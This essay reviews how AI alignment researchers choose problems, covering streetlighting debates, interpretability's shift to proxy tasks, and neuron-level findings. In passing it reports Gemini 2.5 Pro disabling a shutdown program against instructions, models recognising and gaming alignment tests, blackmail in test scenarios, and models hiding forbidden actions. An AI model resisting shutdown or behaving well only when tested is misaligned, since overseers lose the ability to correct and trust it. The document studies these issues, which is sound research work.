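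The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Funders could weaken selection by paying people for longer without results, but Carol would flinch even with a secure salary. If selection is the main cause, newcomers should start on a fair mix of problems, with easy ones becoming dominant later. Most newcomers should instead move to easy problems almost immediately if the main cause is flinching, as Wentworth says they usually do. Training programmes could test these predictions by recording what each participant works on at the start and a few weeks later, and who has left after two years.

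As evidence for flinching, Wentworth mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. Apparently they very reliably adopted a simplifying assumption and then declared the level impossible without it. This suggests that the habit is real, but giving up on a game level is always a mistake because every level has a solution, and nobody knows whether Carol's problem has one.

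Kwa thinks much of what Wentworth calls rationalisation is good method. The mathematician George Pólya advised students to simplify a problem to understand it, and solving an easier version first is a standard technique in complicated engineering. Kwa adds that somebody has to solve the hard version eventually. A researcher who is avoiding the hard problem and one who is following Pólya may therefore do the same work for the first year, but they can be told apart later by whether they return to the hard version.

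Carol may also see nowhere to begin because nobody has yet stated a problem that anyone could work on. Kwa points out that many items on the lists of hard problems are admissions of ignorance, such as the statement that nobody knows what is going on inside a large neural network. He contrasts them with well-defined problems such as Fermat's last theorem and "unlearning", the task of editing a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. He thinks researchers make progress by finding well-defined problems whose solutions will also be useful in a plan for much stronger systems. Another commenter adapted the streetlight joke to make a similar point, that no topic is under a street lamp until somebody builds one there. Defining such problems is slow work, and to outsiders it can look a lot like avoiding the hard ones.

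A reviewer who liked the essay objected instead to Wentworth's assumption that researchers must face the central problem and work backwards from it. The reviewer thinks people with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great alignment work without trying to "solve the problem" directly. On this view, alignment research should aim at a deep scientific understanding of AI, much as Alon would advise. The difficulty with this approach is time, because although curiosity has led to many deep results in mathematics and physics, the people who followed it seldom needed a particular result by a particular date.

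### Doing the hardest part first

The short essay *Focus on the Hardest Part First* advises researchers not to put off the hardest part of a problem. Suppose a plan for alignment requires solutions to problems A, B and C, and C may be impossible. A researcher who starts with A because it looks manageable can make steady progress for years, then find that C can't be solved and all of the work was wasted.

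In an invented example with only A and C, each takes two years. A succeeds 90 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent of the time, so the plan works 18 per cent of the time in either order. Someone who starts with A spends 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 years on average before finishing or giving up. Someone who starts with C spends 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4 years. More generally, a researcher wastes the least time by starting with the part that has the lowest value of

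years needed / chance of failure

This is 20 for A and 2.5 for C. But if C took 20 years, the value for C would be 25, and the researcher should start with A. So the rule is sound when people can find out fairly soon that they can't solve the hardest part. That may not be true of the deepest problems in alignment, where someone can work for a decade without learning whether a solution exists.

The essay makes an exception for starting with A when that work will help with C or show how difficult C is. Commenters would allow it more often. One argued that clearing away the easy parts makes the remaining ones easier to see, and that solving simpler versions builds the necessary tools and intuition. Another would attack C first only if the whole problem is solvable in principle, people couldn't get most of the benefit without the hardest part, and they couldn't easily check that their solutions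 to A and B work. This commenter thinks that combination almost never occurs.

The commenter gave the example of a childcare booking app whose developers want every calendar to be accurate and available at all times. This is impossible when connections fail, so the commenter argued that the company should accept occasional errors and work on checking that its childcare providers have licences. The essay's author replied that a business can make money from a partial solution, whereas people who solve 90 per cent of alignment and then deploy a superintelligent system will still die. The rule therefore depends on every part being necessary, as it would be for a set of core problems. It also suits a single team better than a field, where different people can work on A, B and C at the same time.

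### Talent or incentives

Wentworth puts most of the blame on recruitment. He says effective altruist clubs at universities have brought in many of the field's newcomers, mostly ordinary science and engineering students who lack the skill to get started on the hard problems. He has tried to train people and now thinks nothing can replace years of technical study. In his view, physicists tend to see ways forward as soon as they understand the difficulty. He would recruit more people at their level, with or without a doctorate. He would let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field, where they would encourage each other's work on the core problems.

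His model for such a community is ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, where most participants seemed to him to see ways to tackle the hard problems, and many were making progress. This is weak evidence about physicists in general, because people who had found no way to approach the theory would be less likely to attend, and an approach that looks promising can still fail. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to organise ILIAD, was flattered but objected to the essay's blanket dismissals. He thinks mathematical research on alignment is neglected and possibly crucial, but may arrive too late. He also thinks that if it succeeds, it will do so by engaging with ordinary experimental work.

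Kwa disputes premise 5. Dozens of people with doctorates in physics or machine learning already work on alignment, and the typical participant in MATS, a training programme for new researchers, is now a physics PhD or an experienced professional. If most of the field is streetlighting, as Wentworth believes, many of these people must be doing it too. Kwa therefore blames incentives. He would reward researchers whose plans are at least meant to work for superintelligent systems, and pay more to those whose results are hard to show. He would also hold workshops for progress that does not suit a conference paper.

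The hypothetical field of a hundred newcomers gives some support to Kwa. If better recruits doubled the success rate on hard problems from 10 to 20 per cent, easy work would still make up about 92 per cent of the field after two rounds. If funders instead renewed funding for half of the people who worked on hard problems without results, easy work would make up about 62 per cent. But most of the additional people funded under the second policy would be paid without producing results, and some would never succeed. If Wentworth's recruits got results 70 per cent of the time, they would not need special treatment.

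### Later reviews and a stronger charge

LessWrong users review each year's posts about a year later. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, they nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts from 2024, and 94 people wrote reviews. Kwa gave Wentworth's essay −4 and stood by his earlier reply. He suspected that the essay was popular because of its provocative tone, and most of it read to him like someone with a taste for physics complaining that other researchers have different tastes. The organiser who announced the results listed Kwa's review among the most interesting. Another reviewer disliked the essay's "armchair psychologizing" and found its proposal to recruit smarter people uninteresting. The reviewer who defended curiosity gave the essay +4 and praised its accounts of flinching and recruitment.

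The complaint about psychology applies to premise 4 but not to premise 3. Wentworth has little evidence of what researchers think just before they change the subject, but funders can drive people out of hard problems whatever they think.

In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai argues that work on highly legible problems could do harm, whereas Wentworth thinks easy work is mostly just useless. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. He argues that they are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while such a problem looks unsolved, but would not wait for problems they do not understand. Solving a legible problem would therefore bring the release forward and leave less time for the others. This argument depends on leaders delaying the release, because if they would release the system on the same day either way,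 solving a legible problem would make it safer.

### Counting agendas

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has figures that allow a rough test of the charge. It matches the research agendas of 2025 to the thirteen problems on Dalrymple's list, and one agenda can match several problems.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals that fail in new situations | 29 |
| Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
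| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| Superintelligence can hack supervising software | 13 |
| Systems with different goals all seek power | 8 |
| A confined system may escape | 8 |
| Systems resist correction | 6 |
| Plans should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| People cannot bargain as equals with superintelligence | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Somebody else may deploy an unsafe system first | 3 |
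| Ending the danger requires dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| The necessary plans may be too complex to understand | 0 |

The top three problems account for 79 of the 128 matches, or 62 per cent. The popular problems are not obviously the easy ones, so this concentration is not clear evidence of streetlighting. One of them, goals that fail in new situations, is close to what Soares fears from a sharp left turn. Another, a system that fools its supervisors, is close to the difficulty Carol flinches from. On the other hand, only six agendas concern resistance to correction, which MIRI worked on for years, and two problems have almost no agendas.

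These counts cannot show whether the charge is true, partly because the list represents one school of thought. A low count could mean that researchers are avoiding a core problem, or that most of them do not believe it is one.

An agenda may also address a problem only in name. *Methodology* describes the matches between agendas and problems as the compilers' best guess about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded, so a match is not evidence that the agenda is likely to succeed. For example, research on improving the quality of human ratings is matched to the problem of stopping a superintelligent system from fooling its supervisors. Much of the work on deception consists of tests on today's models, used as substitutes for systems that nobody has built.

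The matching can also miss problems that an agenda addresses. It links no agenda to the problem of plans that are too complex for people to understand, although AI debate could help people judge such plans. Dalrymple offered a solution to all thirteen problems, but the agenda that includes his proposal is matched to only five.

Agendas also differ greatly in size. Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse engineering, the part of interpretability that tries to reconstruct a model's internal algorithms. Five of the six agendas on resistance to correction have staff estimates, which total 13 to 45 people, some of whom may be counted more than once. That problem is more neglected by number of people than by number of agendas. The table leaves out the largest activity, iterative alignment, because it matches none of the thirteen problems, though it is probably the work Wentworth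 would criticise most.

Finally, the review mostly covers publishable work, so it would miss Alice, who learned why a problem was hard, published nothing and left. If many people are like her, more researchers have tried the hard problems than the table suggests, and funders and readers see only the ones who published.

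## Working on a measurable substitute: the case of interpretability

A proxy task is a measurable task on existing AI models that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet. For example, some researchers study deception in today's models because nobody has built the systems they fear. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team would judge its work by proxy tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 improving a score but learned very little from it. Its experience is a useful test of whether substitutes bring researchers closer to solving a hard problem or just give them easier work.

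### What counts as a proxy task

Researchers who want to find hidden motives in powerful future systems can train a current model to pursue a secret aim, then ask colleagues who don't know the aim to discover it. If the colleagues succeed, their methods have some chance of working on later systems. Google DeepMind calls the real goal, finding motives in future systems, the "North Star".

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which anyone can score models or methods, and people who use one normally want a higher score. Researchers can use a benchmark as a proxy task, but they should drop it once higher scores no longer reflect progress toward the real goal. A proxy task can also be much smaller than a benchmark, such as a single prediction that a certain change inside a model will make it stop refusing harmful requests.

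A simplified problem has a different use from a proxy task. Someone who follows Pólya's advice solves an easier problem in the hope of finding an idea that extends to the hard one, and may not measure anything. Garrabrant's logical inductor, for example, simplifies the problem of reasoning by allowing an impractical amount of computing time. It isn't a proxy task, because it gives no feedback on how a method performs on an existing model.

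Biologists study model organisms, such as the fruit fly, because these species are convenient to work with and share much of their biology with other species. AI researchers have borrowed the term for a model they deliberately train to have a harmful trait. The model with the secret aim is a model organism, and discovering the aim is the proxy task. Common descent gives biologists a reason to expect results from flies to carry over to people. AI researchers have a weaker reason to expect their results to carry over to models that acquire a trait by accident, since a trait trained in on purpose may work differently.

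### When success is evidence

Google DeepMind proposes a simple criterion for a good proxy: success on it should make researchers more confident that they have made progress on the real goal. Probability theory gives a way to check this. Let *p* be the chance, before any test, that a method would help with the real goal. Let *a* be the chance that a helpful method passes the test and *b* the chance that an unhelpful one passes. After a pass,

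chance that the method helps = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose a method has a 20 per cent chance of helping with the real problem (*p*), and that helpful methods pass the proxy task 80 per cent of the time (*a*) and unhelpful ones 20 per cent of the time (*b*). A pass then raises the chance that the method helps to 50 per cent. If unhelpful methods pass 70 per cent of the time, a pass raises it only to 22 per cent. Passing a proxy task that nearly every method can pass is therefore almost no evidence that a method helps, however closely the task resembles the real problem.

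Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target. Suppose the researchers in the example try ten versions of each method and report only the best. If each version of an unhelpful method has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. A helpful method will almost certainly pass as well. A pass now raises the researchers' confidence that a method helps from 20 per cent to only about 22 per cent, although the test hasn't changed and nobody has cheated.

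A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could do very well on a test set and still miss a model that plans its deception carefully. The exercise with the secret aim had a similar weakness in practice. The investigators received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so a few of their solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Google DeepMind admires the study but doubts that such a search would work in a real case.

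The team recommends regularly looking for ways a proxy could differ from the real goal, and adding conditions that make the task more realistic. For example, a researcher preparing for a system too clever for people to follow could agree not to read the current model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model. Where even the best available proxy is poor, the team would usually wait for more capable models. Its example is detecting deception in systems that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which it considers extremely important but hard to study productively yet. Like Hamming, the team would set an important problem aside until there is a reasonable way to attack it. A field that follows this rule can measure its progress, but it may neglect a core problem until someone finds a good proxy.

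### Why researchers thought networks mix concepts

A neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives and outputs one number, its activation. The obvious way to understand a network is to find out what activates each neuron. Early researchers found many neurons that matched recognisable concepts, but others seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

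The leading explanation was superposition. On this theory, a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several unrelated patterns. For example, a network with two neurons could store three concepts as arrows 120 degrees apart:

*d*₁ = (1, 0)  *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)  *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The strength of a concept is calculated by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in the concept's arrow and adding the results. If only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the strengths of the three concepts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network can treat negative values as zero, so it gets the right answer. If the first two concepts are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and each of the two has a strength of 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme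 therefore works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

If networks pack concepts like this, nobody can learn much from a single neuron, because the concepts it combines have nothing to do with each other. Researchers would have to separate the concepts first. They hoped to do this with sparse autoencoders, second networks that they train to break a model's activity into many components. Let *x* be the list of activations at one point in the model. The sparse autoencoder describes *x* with a much longer list of component strengths *f*ᵢ, most of them zero, and gives each component a direction *d*ᵢ. It then reconstructs the activity as

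*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

where *b* is a constant. In a common version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for using many components, with λ setting the balance between them. Researchers hoped that each component would represent one concept, which they could name by reading the passages that activate the component. The formula does not guarantee this, because neither term measures whether a person can understand a component.

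### A score that taught researchers little

Researchers judged sparse autoencoders mainly by the same two quantities, reconstruction error and sparsity. A new design counted as better if it reconstructed a model's activity more accurately with the same number of active components. To measure accuracy, they often replaced the model's real activity with the reconstruction and checked how much worse the model became at predicting the next word. A model's loss measures the error in its predictions, so lower is better. A popular score compared the result with the loss when researchers set the activity to zero:

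loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 2, the loss with the reconstruction 2.5 and the loss with zeros 12, the score is 95 per cent, even though a rise from 2 to 2.5 can mean a severe drop in ability. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders at a single layer usually made a model as weak as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao agreed that the score is misleadingly high. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that researchers didn't know how to judge the quality of a sparse autoencoder, though he guessed that the tool could be useful anyway.

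The team learned that the method still worked on large models, and it found designs with lower error. But perfect reconstruction seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what they could do with a slightly smaller error. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change of strategy, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

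Goodhart's law explains only part of this, because it describes a measure that starts out informative and loses its value when people pursue it too hard. Here, researchers had never established how the score was related to the understanding they wanted, so even an improvement made without gaming the score was weak evidence of progress. The work resembled streetlighting, because researchers could see the score improve without knowing whether they were closer to what they were looking for.

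### What the team learned from tasks

The team learned more once it asked what people could do with sparse autoencoders. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable components would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning. The one partial exception was a study in which they seemed better for detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

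Sparse autoencoders did much better when researchers didn't know what to look for. Researchers studying why models make things up came across components that were active only for people and things the model could recall facts about. To test whether the components really had this role, they changed their strength. Depending on the change, the model either invented facts where it would otherwise have answered "I don't know", or answered "I don't know" to easy questions. Other researchers used sparse autoencoders to discover a model's hidden aim.

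Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are good for suggesting hypotheses, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. One such method is a linear probe, which detects a concept from a weighted sum of activations. After these results, the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team thought they had some use, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. Researchers elsewhere still use them, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described them as a valuable tool.

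### Making a model stop noticing tests

The team's favourite example of a good proxy task comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the measured rate of misbehaviour fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The tests therefore no longer worked as a proxy for how the model would behave in real use.

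A small group led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's activity on two prompts, roughly "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". The difference between them is a steering vector, a direction that stands for awareness of being tested. The researchers subtracted it while the model worked:

new activity = old activity − *c* × (activity in a test − activity with a real user)

where *c* sets the strength of the change. The measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, although the field had put years of work into them and Google DeepMind's team would have expected them to help.

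The 8 per cent is hard to interpret, because subtracting the vector could have caused misbehaviour directly if the vector also contained something related to bad conduct. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but says researchers have to check for it. The vector may also represent awareness of fiction rather than of tests in particular. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make blackmail more likely in the test scenarios, so the result depends on which vector the researchers choose. They can't just choose the one that produces the most misbehaviour, because they would then be optimising the number they want to measure.

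The example is also weak evidence for starting with a proxy task, since the project began when somebody wondered what would happen if the model believed it was in real use. Lindsey told the team that objective tasks are useful for checking a result at the end but don't help him much during the research.

### The pragmatic turn and its limits

The team had previously aimed at reverse engineering, which meant explaining nearly all of a network's workings. Over the year before its December 2025 announcement, it gave this up for problems that suited its skills and that it thought had to be solved for advanced AI to go well. It did so partly because it was disappointed with progress, its own and other people's, and partly because current models show more of the behaviour that worries researchers. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would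 help if very advanced AI arrives in two to five years.

It also now tries the simplest method first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when the researchers asked it not to. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they never needed to look inside the network. The explanation may not hold for every model, because another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

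Researchers can still follow their curiosity under the new strategy, but they should stop after a set period, ideally two weeks, and look for a task that confirms what they have found. If they find none, the team advises at most one extension. This is a form of tractability screening, and how many good projects it rejects depends on how early they show results. If a worthwhile project has a 20 per cent chance of producing something convincing in any two weeks, a researcher who allows one two-week extension will abandon 64 per cent of such projects. The team reduces this loss by letting people try another approach to the same problem, and says that areas with slower experiments need longer periods.

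The rule might have ended one of Lindsey's own student projects. The project began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and the students spent a month or two without a clear aim. Eventually they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent the character. They could then measure whether fixing this direction at a high value makes the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind accepts that a group with unusually good taste and early access to new models can justify exploring for longer, but doesn't expect this to apply to most readers.

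The team's claim about the field is more modest than the change in its own work. It says that it can't rule out that reverse engineering would succeed with more time and money, and that some researchers should keep trying. It recommends a pragmatic approach to the next person deciding what to work on, partly because it thinks many researchers choose basic science for its appeal. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work there should be, and they find it hard to tell whether reverse engineering is overcrowded. They also admit that the most important discoveries may come disproportionately from research without a planned use. Much of their reasoning would lose its force if advanced AI turns out to be very different from today's language models, though they point out that this is true of almost all experimental safety research.

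### Objections to the turn

A commenter on the announcement objected to asking in advance how research will be useful. Isaac Newton and Charles Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and the commenter thinks they would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. Newton and Darwin both succeeded, so their examples don't show how often undirected curiosity fails. But the commenter is right that asking in advance has a drawback, because researchers can't write down the steps from a discovery to its uses before they know what the discovery is.

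The same commenter distinguished engineering approaches to alignment, which may reduce the danger without anyone knowing beforehand that they will, from scientific approaches, which would provide that knowledge. On this view, reverse engineering was a scientific approach, and its pragmatic replacement could drift from making models safer towards producing evidence to persuade politicians. Work on test awareness could serve either purpose, since a better test helps developers correct a model but also provides material for a report.

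Another commenter replied that most progress comes from limited improvements, and that several of the methods the critic dismissed as engineering could prevent a catastrophe. The two disagree more about how hard alignment is than about interpretability. If partial safeguards together may be enough, the field doesn't need a complete theory of what happens inside a network, and reverse engineering isn't a core problem. But if nobody can trust a safeguard without such a theory, improving safeguards one at a time may never be enough.

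A third commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that created the danger. The critic answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that their successors put this aside to pursue measurable results. The critic admitted that such explanations are easy to find afterwards.

Studying a network's internal activity also takes more time and equipment than reading its answers. If funders compare the two approaches on the same task, an internal method can lose even though researchers have learned something from it about how networks work, and its developers may have to stop. Google DeepMind replies that proxy tasks, such as the search for a secret aim, can test understanding directly. But a researcher who has learned something general about networks may need years to find a task on which that knowledge gives an advantage.

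### Anthropic follows a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team had also long aimed to explain neural networks fully, by dividing them into understandable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a shift towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic research on how models think and how training affects their behaviour.

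Part of the reason is that developers need interpretability sooner than they once expected. They can still catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" during such incidents, and they can't wait ten years for a complete theory of neural networks.

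Progress also affected the decision. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate its internal activity into ordinary text work well enough for Anthropic to use them in its monitoring. These tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in May 2026, describes one of these tools. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe its activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The measure they optimise is again reconstruction error. But they also tested the tool on the kind of work they want it for, and found that AI agents with it did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned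 model. During the safety review of Claude Opus 4.6, they used it to find cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. Training directly rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction, not accurate ones, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods. Sparse autoencoders had the same weakness, but in 2024 researchers relied much more on the reconstruction score.

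### Was the starting assumption wrong?

Less than two months before Anthropic's announcement, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks had never been as tangled as researchers thought. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the view he now rejects. In 2019 he and his colleague Chris Olah found a group of connected neurons in the image model InceptionV1 in which the representation of a car seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing it in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could read it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published example of the right kind.

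Cammarata blames much of the confusion in InceptionV1 on faults in its design and on weak tools. He and his colleagues had found almost no understandable neurons in the original model's last layer. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons. The neurons in a smaller version represented broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. They didn't mix unrelated concepts to save space, although superposition would predict that they would.

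Cammarata explains many neurons that seem to have a mix of jobs by the way they develop during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure.

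The estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against taking the figure too precisely. Goodfire has a commercial interest in interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that the head of OpenAI took particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a possible acquisition or partnership.

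A technical study by his colleagues, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), supports part of the argument. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they tested in a newer Qwen model, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. From a description alone, another model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. These tasks are proxies for understanding, and success at them is less likely to be accidental than a person's impression that a neuron makes sense. But they also found some neurons that do mix concepts.

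Anthropic published related findings on 23 November 2026, ten days before Lindsey's announcement. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This does not show that each neuron has a single meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

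Readable neurons may not make a whole network easy to explain. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or part of a word to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent or less. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but someone explaining one step of the largest model's reasoning still has about twenty times as many neurons to account for. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, writes that nobody outside the frontier labs knows whether interpretability methods work on the labs' unpublished designs, although some of them probably do.

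### Correction or retreat

One can read these events as a field correcting itself. Researchers adopted a promising tool, learned little from its score, tried it on tasks where failure would be clear, and then moved people to other work. Google DeepMind's team thinks it would have struggled to reach its conclusion about sparse autoencoders confidently if it had kept looking at reconstruction error. By Kwa's standard, the team was right to consider tractability as well as relevance. A company that has to investigate attacks by its own models also has good reason to want tools that work within 18 months.

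On the less flattering reading, two leading teams gave up a deep question just as it was becoming easier. When Google DeepMind's team announced its new strategy, ten months before Cammarata's essay, it had already moved away from reverse engineering. It had judged that goal partly by the poor results of tools built on the assumption Cammarata disputes. Researchers could learn from the tasks that sparse autoencoders lost to simpler methods, but not whether the cause was the tool, the theory of superposition or the difficulty of explaining networks at all. Cammarata reached his answer by returning to old evidence and studying neurons for many months, which a researcher working in two-week periods would have found hard to do.

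The second reading goes too far if it implies that the original goal is nearly within reach. Google DeepMind had other reasons for doubt besides superposition. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Models also now work through long series of steps and use other software. Clean neurons would not remove either difficulty. Anthropic was supporting research on neurons when it announced its new priorities.

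Tasks can also help researchers decide how much the neuron findings matter. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had similarly mixed results, but neurons need no second network, so researchers can get these results with less compute.

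The pragmatic teams therefore had good evidence for working less on sparse autoencoders, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone can explain a whole network. If neuron-based methods start to beat simple ones at finding a model's hidden goals or suppressing its awareness of being tested, the case for returning to reverse engineering will be much stronger. If they don't, the teams could have been right to stop reverse engineering even if Cammarata is right about superposition.

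## Spreading researchers over rival approaches

Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse engineer neural networks, but it wanted some researchers elsewhere to continue. A field may need people on an approach that most of its members consider second best. Philosophers call the way a research community spreads its people over rival approaches the division of cognitive labour. Since 1990, they have built mathematical models to find out which spread would be best and whether researchers would arrive at it if they chose for themselves.

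### When everyone follows the evidence

Kitcher (1990) began *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with an imagined story about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials give off. In it, the evidence favours the phlogiston theory by 51 to 49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when Antoine Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist adopts the better-supported theory, the whole profession switches theories as soon as the news arrives. Each chemist has responded correctly to the evidence, but nobody is left working on the phlogiston theory, which is still almost as likely to be true.

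Geology provides a less extreme example. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move the continents in the way Alfred Wegener had proposed. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing Wegener's theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

Du Toit arguably didn't need to believe in continental drift to work on it. Kitcher accepts this distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it, but he doesn't think it solves the problem. Someone who only wants to hold true beliefs has no reason to spend years on a theory that is probably false. Doing so makes sense for someone who wants the whole community to find the truth and can rely on colleagues to pursue the likelier theory.

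### Twelve researchers and two methods

Kitcher's main model concerns methods, which are simpler to analyse than theories. In it, some chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess at the structure and build models of it. The chance that a method succeeds rises towards a ceiling as more chemists use it.

Suppose there are 12 chemists, and that with *n* people the chances of success are

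X-rays: 0.8*n* / (*n* + 4)  models: 0.4*n* / (*n* + 4)

With equal numbers of people, X-rays are twice as likely to work. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − chance for X-rays) × (1 − chance for models)

| Chemists on X-rays | Chemists on models | X-rays succeed | Models succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 60.0% | 0% | 60.0% |
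| 11 | 1 | 58.7% | 8.0% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 2 | 57.1% | 13.3% | 62.9% |
| 9 | 3 | 55.4% | 17.1% | 63.0% |
| 8 | 4 | 53.3% | 20.0% | 62.7% |
| 6 | 6 | 48.0% | 24.0% | 60.5% |

The best split is 9 to 3, but it beats putting everyone on X-rays by only three percentage points. Switching one chemist to the other method gains two of those points, so the exact split hardly matters after that.

Kitcher's own version assumes that the two methods never both succeed, which simplifies the algebra. In one case he gives each method a chance of *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its ceiling and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. A community of *N* people should then divide only if

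ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ < *kN*

and, if so, the number on the better method should be

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

With ceilings of 60 and 30 per cent and *k* = 0.1, a community of 12 should put nine or ten people on the better method, but a community of six should put everyone on it. A small field therefore has less reason than a large one to divide its researchers between methods.

### Why ambition can help

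Chemists who each choose the method more likely to succeed all choose X-rays. A chemist working alone would have a 16 per cent chance of success with X-rays and an 8 per cent chance with models. Knowing what the others are doing doesn't change the decision. If 11 chemists already use X-rays, the twelfth can join a team with a 60 per cent chance of success or work alone on models with an 8 per cent chance.

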